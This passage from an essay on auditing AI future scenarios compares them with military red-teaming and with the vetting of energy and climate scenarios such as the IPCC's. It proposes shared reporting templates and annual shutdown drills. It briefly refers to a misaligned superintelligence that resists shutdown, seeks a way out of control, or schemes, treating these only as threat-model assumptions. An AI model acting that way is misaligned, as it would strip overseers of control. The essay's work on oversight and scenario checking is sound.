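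Each assumption also needs a named owner who will update the scenario when the evidence changes. Assigning responsibility isn't enough. At the Pentagon, two of the three offices in charge of the shared scenarios withdrew while the services went on using those scenarios. An owner also needs time, a budget and a successor. Authors who move on to another project should at least mark the old scenario as no longer maintained.

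Other parts of military practice are harder to apply to AI scenarios. A red cell playing a foreign army can study that army's past wars, training and equipment. A red cell playing a superintelligence has no past example to draw on, and experiments with current AI systems only partly make up for that. Its failure to find a way out is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than the same failure would be for an ordinary military plan.

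Military planners also share a doctrine, which gives them common definitions and many agreed rules. AI scenario writers have no shared doctrine. CFG and GO-Science, for example, treat the danger from less capable systems differently. A review of an AI scenario will therefore often end in a dispute about how AI works. Reviewers should then record the competing rules instead of forcing a rating.

Finally, armed forces can test parts of a plan with real people and equipment. Nobody can safely rehearse a contest with a misaligned superintelligence, but people can practice some of the human side. Two friendly countries could practice inspecting each other's chips, and a company could measure how long its staff take to shut down every copy of a current model. If that took three days, a scenario in which the staff need only an hour to shut down a more capable system that resists would need an explanation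 for the faster shutdown.

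## How energy and climate scenarios are checked

Unlike writers of AI scenarios, energy and climate researchers can compare decades of old scenarios with what happened. In one tradition, researchers write stories about the future and judge for themselves whether the parts fit together. In the other, they feed assumptions into a computer model whose equations make the totals add up. Most large climate scenarios now combine a story with a model run.

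### Stories and equations

During the 1960s, Pierre Wack's group at Royal Dutch/Shell asked managers to picture the company floating down a "river of oil". Smooth water stood for trouble-free growth in production, and rapids for technical, economic or political trouble. The worst rapids came from the growing market power of a few oil-producing countries, especially Saudi Arabia. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, a review of long-term American energy forecasts, credit the exercise with helping Shell respond more readily when Arab producers imposed an oil embargo in 1973.

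The people who write such stories are usually the only ones who judge their coherence, so the quality of the stories depends heavily on who takes part. This was probably enough at Shell, where the aim was to get managers thinking about an embargo, which would have helped them even if other parts of the story contradicted each other. But this approach gives outsiders little to check.

In an energy model, the energy that mines, wells and power stations supply has to equal what people use plus what is lost on the way, so a mismatch points to a mistake. For example, Craig and colleagues list the sources of American energy in 2000 as 63% oil and gas, 22% coal, 22% nuclear power and 7% renewables, which adds up to 114%. The nuclear figure repeats the coal figure, and changing it to 8% would bring the total to 100%. A reader can find this error and guess the correction without knowing anything about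 energy.

The models have no similar equations for politics. A modeller who wants emissions to fall can enter a high carbon price for every country from 2030, and the model will calculate a matching energy system without testing whether any government could keep that price in place through an election.

A large model can also make its inputs look like findings. In the early 1980s Will Keepin, a visiting scholar at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, examined a study of future energy supply that had taken the institute several years and millions of dollars. He reproduced its results almost exactly with a hand calculator and some of its main input assumptions. The study's arithmetic was consistent, but those assumptions largely determined the results. Keepin concluded that the projections were "opinion, rather than credible scientific analysis".

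### Testing the IPCC's storylines

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, combined the two traditions in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000). The report set out four storylines about the 21st century, and modelling teams quantified them. The A1 storyline had variants that relied on fossil fuels, on other energy sources (A1T) or on a balance of both. In A2, regions interact little, the world's population keeps growing and technology changes more slowly than in the other storylines.

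The writing team relied mainly on the storylines to prevent inconsistency. For example, they thought it would be "rather inconsistent" to combine rapid technological change with stagnant incomes. But they used their own judgment to decide what was consistent, and they gave that judgment as their explanation for matching one population projection to two of the storylines. They treated all four storylines as equally possible.

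In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) tested this judgment with cross-impact balances, a method that scores how each factor influences the others. They found that the four storylines varied widely in consistency and that the set contained too few futures with very carbon-intensive development.

Vanessa Schweizer had reached similar results in her doctoral research. In the *2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, she explains that some of the IPCC's scenarios described trends that reinforce one another, while others described unstable periods of transition, which are a poor guide to a whole century. Some futures with emissions possibly higher than any in the IPCC's report were perfectly consistent, and stayed so when she changed the scores. The A1T scenario, which had the lowest carbon dioxide emissions,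 became much more consistent when she strengthened the influence of global environmental policy.

Schweizer notes that global emissions had recently been tracking the highest rates the IPCC considered, as her analysis would suggest. That agreement covered only a few years, and her analysis, like any other of its kind, rests on disputable scores. Her stronger result is that the published set left out storylines that had nothing wrong with them. A reader could not have found this gap by checking the published storylines one at a time.

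Futures can drop out of a set for several reasons. The IPCC left out stories of global breakdown, partly because people living through one would have more urgent problems than emissions. It also described two fossil-heavy versions of A1, one based on coal and the other on unconventional oil and gas, but merged them into a single group while governments were approving the summary. An auditor who notices a missing future should ask who removed it and at what stage.

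### Saying which policy a scenario assumes

Schweizer recommended treating energy and emissions policy as factors in their own right. Otherwise a reader cannot tell whether emissions fall in a scenario because of technology or because the author has assumed, without saying so, that governments act.

In 1973, President Nixon's administration published a chart for Project Independence on which American oil imports fell to zero by 1980. Imports were in fact higher in 1980 than in 1973. *What Can History Teach Us?* describes the chart as a sketch to support a political goal, based on the recollection of an author who worked in Washington at the time. The chart attributed the fall to "conservation and expanded production" but didn't specify which measures had to pass, so nobody could use it to work out what had gone wrong.

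Scenario makers now often state the assumption openly. The International Energy Agency named its Stated Policies Scenario after the scenario's main condition. The Medium emissions scenario for CMIP7, the next international round of climate-model experiments, assumes that governments continue their current level of effort. In a passage quoted by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., its designers state this assumption and warn readers not to treat the scenario as the most likely future.

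This label changes what would count against the scenario. If governments adopt much stricter policies and emissions fall below the Medium path, the scenario hasn't been refuted, because its condition wasn't met. If policy stays the same and emissions fall below the path anyway, the modellers were wrong about technology or the economy. The distinction also matters because, as Craig and colleagues point out, a forecast of trouble may fail by persuading people to prevent it.

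GO-Science's decision to leave UK policy out of its AI scenarios works the same way. Other AI scenarios could carry similar labels, such as "companies keep spending the same share of their budgets on safety". If a company then doubled that share and caught a scheming model, readers would know the scenario's condition no longer held.

### From a storyline to a model run

A consistent story and a consistent model run can contradict each other. For example, a storyline might describe governments too weak to collect taxes, while the attached model run has every country charging a rising carbon tax. The energy totals balance and the story makes sense, so checking either one alone would miss the contradiction.

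This can happen because people have to translate words into numbers. Ross and Ross observe that the translation still relies heavily on the modeller's interpretation and the numbers may be only loosely tied to the story. The IPCC's storylines left a lot of room for interpretation. Even scenarios with the same main assumptions about population and economic growth gave quite different results.

Weimer-Jehle and colleagues use "context scenarios" to address part of the problem. They first use cross-impact balances to build consistent descriptions of society and politics, and then choose the energy model's inputs to match. This tests the political assumptions before the model runs. Researchers have also applied cross-impact balances to the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), the five narratives that succeeded the IPCC's storylines. This exposed behaviour that was hard to see in models without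 social factors such as the quality of government.

In the German study by Ross and Ross, a second panel of simulated experts turns the selected story into figures for energy demand and carbon prices. The researchers keep the full transcripts, so a critic can trace any figure back to the discussion that produced it. This is rare and valuable, but the transcripts exceed 250,000 words, which few people will read, and a figure may be bad even if it can be traced.

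AI scenarios with technical appendices have the same gap. In Take-off, for example, the computing power in the story does not match the growth rate in the methodology. An auditor should pick a few sentences from the story, find the number that represents each, and check whether a different number would fit the sentence equally well.

### Vetting thousands of scenarios

The IPCC had too many scenarios to examine one by one for its Sixth Assessment Report. The report's database, which IIASA hosts, contains 3,131 scenarios from 188 modelling frameworks, including national and sectoral ones. To be included, a scenario had to appear in a peer-reviewed paper accepted by 11 October 2021 or in a report that the IPCC considered eligible.

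Kikstra and colleagues (2022) report that teams submitted 2,266 scenarios with global data during a 22-month open call. The IPCC compared them with historical statistics, reasoning that a model that misrepresents the present is a poor guide to the future. According to the IPCC's *Sixth Assessment Report Working Group III*, 1,686 passed, or about three quarters. Of these, 1,202 contained enough data for researchers to classify them by temperature. The other 484 lacked the necessary data but had not failed a consistency test.

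Riahi, Clarke and colleagues have since repeated the exercise with newer scenarios and data. In *Mitigation benchmarks from the 2025 community update of global emissions pathways*, they compared 1,595 scenarios with reference values for 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2025. They mostly allowed deviations of up to 25%, and larger ones for 2020 because of the pandemic. The table gives some of the results for 2025. An exajoule (EJ) is a billion billion joules, and the United States uses roughly 100 EJ a year.

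| Quantity in 2025 | Reference value | Pass | Fail | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CO₂ from energy and industry | 39.4 billion tonnes | 1,406 | 140 | 49 |
| Coal | 200 EJ | 572 | 966 | 57 |
| Gas | 165 EJ | 1,387 | 151 | 57 |
| Oil | 198 EJ | 1,462 | 76 | 57 |
| Nuclear power | 9 EJ | 840 | 698 | 57 |

Far more scenarios fail on coal than on emissions. At least 777 pass on emissions but fail on coal, so checking only total emissions would have missed these failures. This is a good reason to test a scenario's parts as well as its headline result.

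The coal result also depends heavily on the choice of reference value for 2025 and the choice of tolerance. The reference value is extrapolated from earlier statistics and is a quarter higher than the value for 2020. With a 25% tolerance, a scenario fails if its coal use in 2025 is below about 150 EJ, only 6% less than the reference for 2020. With a 20% tolerance, a scenario with coal use unchanged since 2020 would narrowly fail.

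Most of these scenarios don't contradict themselves. The *Summary* of the newest criteria, from the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), explains that a scenario that fails "is or has become impossible", often because it is old. For example, a 2019 scenario in which the world quickly gave up coal may have been coherent, but that didn't happen.

Riahi and colleagues apply a separate set of checks to the near future. A nuclear plant takes at least five years to plan and build, so a plant that nobody had announced by 2025 will not be running in 2030. They use this to set an upper limit on nuclear capacity in 2030, and raise a major concern about 467 of the 1,346 scenarios that report nuclear capacity. They also flag scenarios with too little wind or solar power, since pessimism about a technology can be as unrealistic as optimism. After these checks, 162 scenarios remained, about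 a tenth of the original collection, and these are the basis for the new benchmarks.

Some of the flags turned out to be false alarms. The reported solar capacity in several older models was far too low for the solar electricity generated. The IAMC's *Descriptions* of the criteria explain that the reviewers downgraded the most serious flags where generation was high enough. They published this exception and the reason for it, so anyone can challenge it.

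### New rules for the next assessment

Scientists are collecting scenarios for the Seventh Assessment Report through the Scenario Compass Initiative, the community project behind the 2025 update. The IAMC's *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative* set a deadline of 29 September 2026 for scenarios to be considered in the first draft of the report on cutting emissions. Scenarios for quantitative assessment must come from a formal model and run to at least 2040.

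The Scenario Compass Initiative's *Contribution to IPCC AR7* describes a vetting process in which IPCC authors may mark some data as "not fit-for-purpose" for parts of the report, but the database will not exclude scenarios. This makes sense because a scenario with outdated coal figures may still be useful for studying diets or land. Modellers can run the checks privately before they publish, and outsiders will get most of the data sooner than last time.

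The criteria are also changing. The IAMC's newest version mostly allows a 20% deviation from past energy data and adds checks on farmland, forests, crop yields and food. Each criterion has one written reason for including it and another for its threshold. *Scenario Evaluation Criteria* (Verpoort, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) publishes the full set as a versioned computer file, so different groups can apply the same rules and see when one has changed.

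None of these checks covers the stories behind the numbers. *Key Benchmarks of Global Emissions Scenarios 2025* (Scheifinger, Riahi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the numerical assumptions in recent scenarios span wide ranges, but most scenarios still follow just two of the SSPs, SSP1 and SSP2. The organisers of the new collection are asking for scenarios that depart from the middle of the road. Until they get them, hundreds of model runs with different numbers may rest on the same few opinions about society.

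### Why forecasts for the year 2000 failed

Forecasters often made predictions for the year 2000 because it was a round number, so Craig and colleagues could compare dozens of forecasts with the outcome. Nearly all were too high. The table shows four: a 1963 study by the research institute Resources for the Future, a 1972 government forecast by Dupree and West, Dupree's 1975 revision, and a 1979 forecast by the economists Hudson and Jorgenson.

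| Forecast of US energy use in 2000 | EJ | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963 (medium case) | 141 | +37% |
| Dupree and West, 1972 | 201 | +95% |
| Dupree, revised 1975 | 172 | +67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | 168 | +63% |
| Actual | 103 | |

Craig and colleagues did not sort the failures into inconsistencies and wrong assumptions, but their examples point overwhelmingly to wrong assumptions that many forecasters shared. American energy use had risen in step with the economy for decades, and forecasters expected this to continue. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, people and firms learned to use energy more efficiently, and energy use stopped rising in step with the economy. Forecasts that assumed the old relationship were internally consistent but wrong.

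In their forecast, Hudson and Jorgenson got energy prices about right but used a faulty rule to predict consumption from them. Later researchers found that models of this kind give the correct consumption for 2000 only with prices several times higher than the real ones. They attributed this to the models' inability to represent how technology responds to events. If prices had soared, the forecast might have come true and the faulty rule would have gone unnoticed.

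The 1963 study's forecast for 1980 was almost exactly right because energy use grew faster than expected in the 1960s and slower in the 1970s, and the two errors cancelled out. Its forecast for 2000 was 37% too high. An AI scenario that matches events in its second year may likewise be right for the wrong reasons.

The closest example to a contradiction is a projection by the engineer Chauncey Starr. He assumed that the share of energy used to generate electricity would keep growing by 2.6% a year, as it had for decades, and reach 50% in 2000. At that rate, the share would pass 100% in about 2027. A 50% share in 2000 was possible, although the actual figure was 33%. But extending the projection further would have shown that the growth had to slow eventually.

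A consistency audit would therefore have passed most of these forecasts. A table of their assumptions could have helped more, because a reader who saw "energy use rises with the economy" in every column might have asked what would happen if it stopped being true. Schweizer tried a similar remedy in a study of American electricity demand in 2050, looking for reasons why demand might be very high or very low. Widespread plug-in hybrid cars alone could add about 40% to a simple projection, while greater efficiency could cut expected demand by about 40%. Her range was much wider than the official one, although the official projections ended in 2030 and so had less time to diverge.

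Expert review might not have helped much. Craig and colleagues describe a survey in which almost 200 energy experts graded a dozen studies from the 1970s. One was Amory Lovins's "soft path", a scenario of high efficiency and renewable energy. Experts who favoured growth and nuclear power gave its analytical quality an E, the lowest possible grade, while those with strong environmental concerns gave it an A−. The scenario's figure for total energy use in 2000 turned out to be almost exactly right, but Lovins had also expected energy use to be falling by then, with no nuclear power and far more renewable energy than there was. Neither grade looks fair, and the grades measured the experts' agreement with Lovins at least as much as the quality of his work.

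An accurate forecast can also leave planners unprepared for a crisis. California suffered repeated power cuts in 2000 and 2001, although the state's forecasts of peak demand had generally been within 5% of actual demand. The cuts resulted from a dry winter that reduced hydroelectric supply, growing demand in neighbouring states, simultaneous plant shutdowns, and market rules that encouraged manipulation. Almost nobody had considered these possibilities together.

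### What AI scenarios could borrow

A common reporting template would be the easiest thing to copy. Authors of AI scenarios could publish a small file with a value for each year, covering for example:

- the computing power used in the largest training run
- the leading developer's share of the world's AI computing power
- how much AI speeds up AI research
- how long people would need to shut down every copy of the leading system
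- who can order that shutdown

With such files in a shared database, a program could compare all published scenarios in seconds and show where information is missing. Climate reviewers record "insufficient reporting" separately from failure, and the short alternatives to Plan A in *AI 2040* would get that label for alignment.

AI researchers could also adopt numbered rules with written reasons, and check scenarios against them every year. Lead times are a good basis for rules, because nobody can use a data centre before someone has built and powered it. A scenario that events have overtaken could stay in the database with a label saying so. Unlike the climate database, an AI scenario database would have to accept stories without a formal model, because most AI scenarios don't have one. People would have to work out many of the values from the text, and they would sometimes disagree.

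Balance checks work for only some parts of an AI scenario. Chips, electricity and money can be added up, so the developers' shares of computing power in *AI 2027* cannot total more than 100%. Alignment and control have no such total, because a company can lose control of its AI system without any other person or company gaining it. An incorrect entry therefore can't be detected from the sum, as it was when the total for American energy came to 114%.

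Craig and colleagues use four conditions from Hodges and Dewar at RAND to judge whether a model's predictions deserve high confidence. People must be able to observe the situation, its structure must stay constant over time, its structure must also stay constant when factors outside the model vary, and there must be plenty of accurate data. Long-range energy models fail the second and third conditions. Premises about whether people can control advanced AI probably fail all four, because nobody can observe a system's goals directly and there are no long records of people trying to correct or stop such systems.

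Companies could start some of those records now by making the shutdown drill suggested earlier an annual exercise and publishing the results. Scenario writers in the early 2030s would then have several years of figures to compare with their stories. They would still have to ask whether figures from weaker systems apply to stronger ones, because a pattern can end even after a long record. The link between energy use and economic growth had decades of data behind it in 1972 and stopped holding in 1973.
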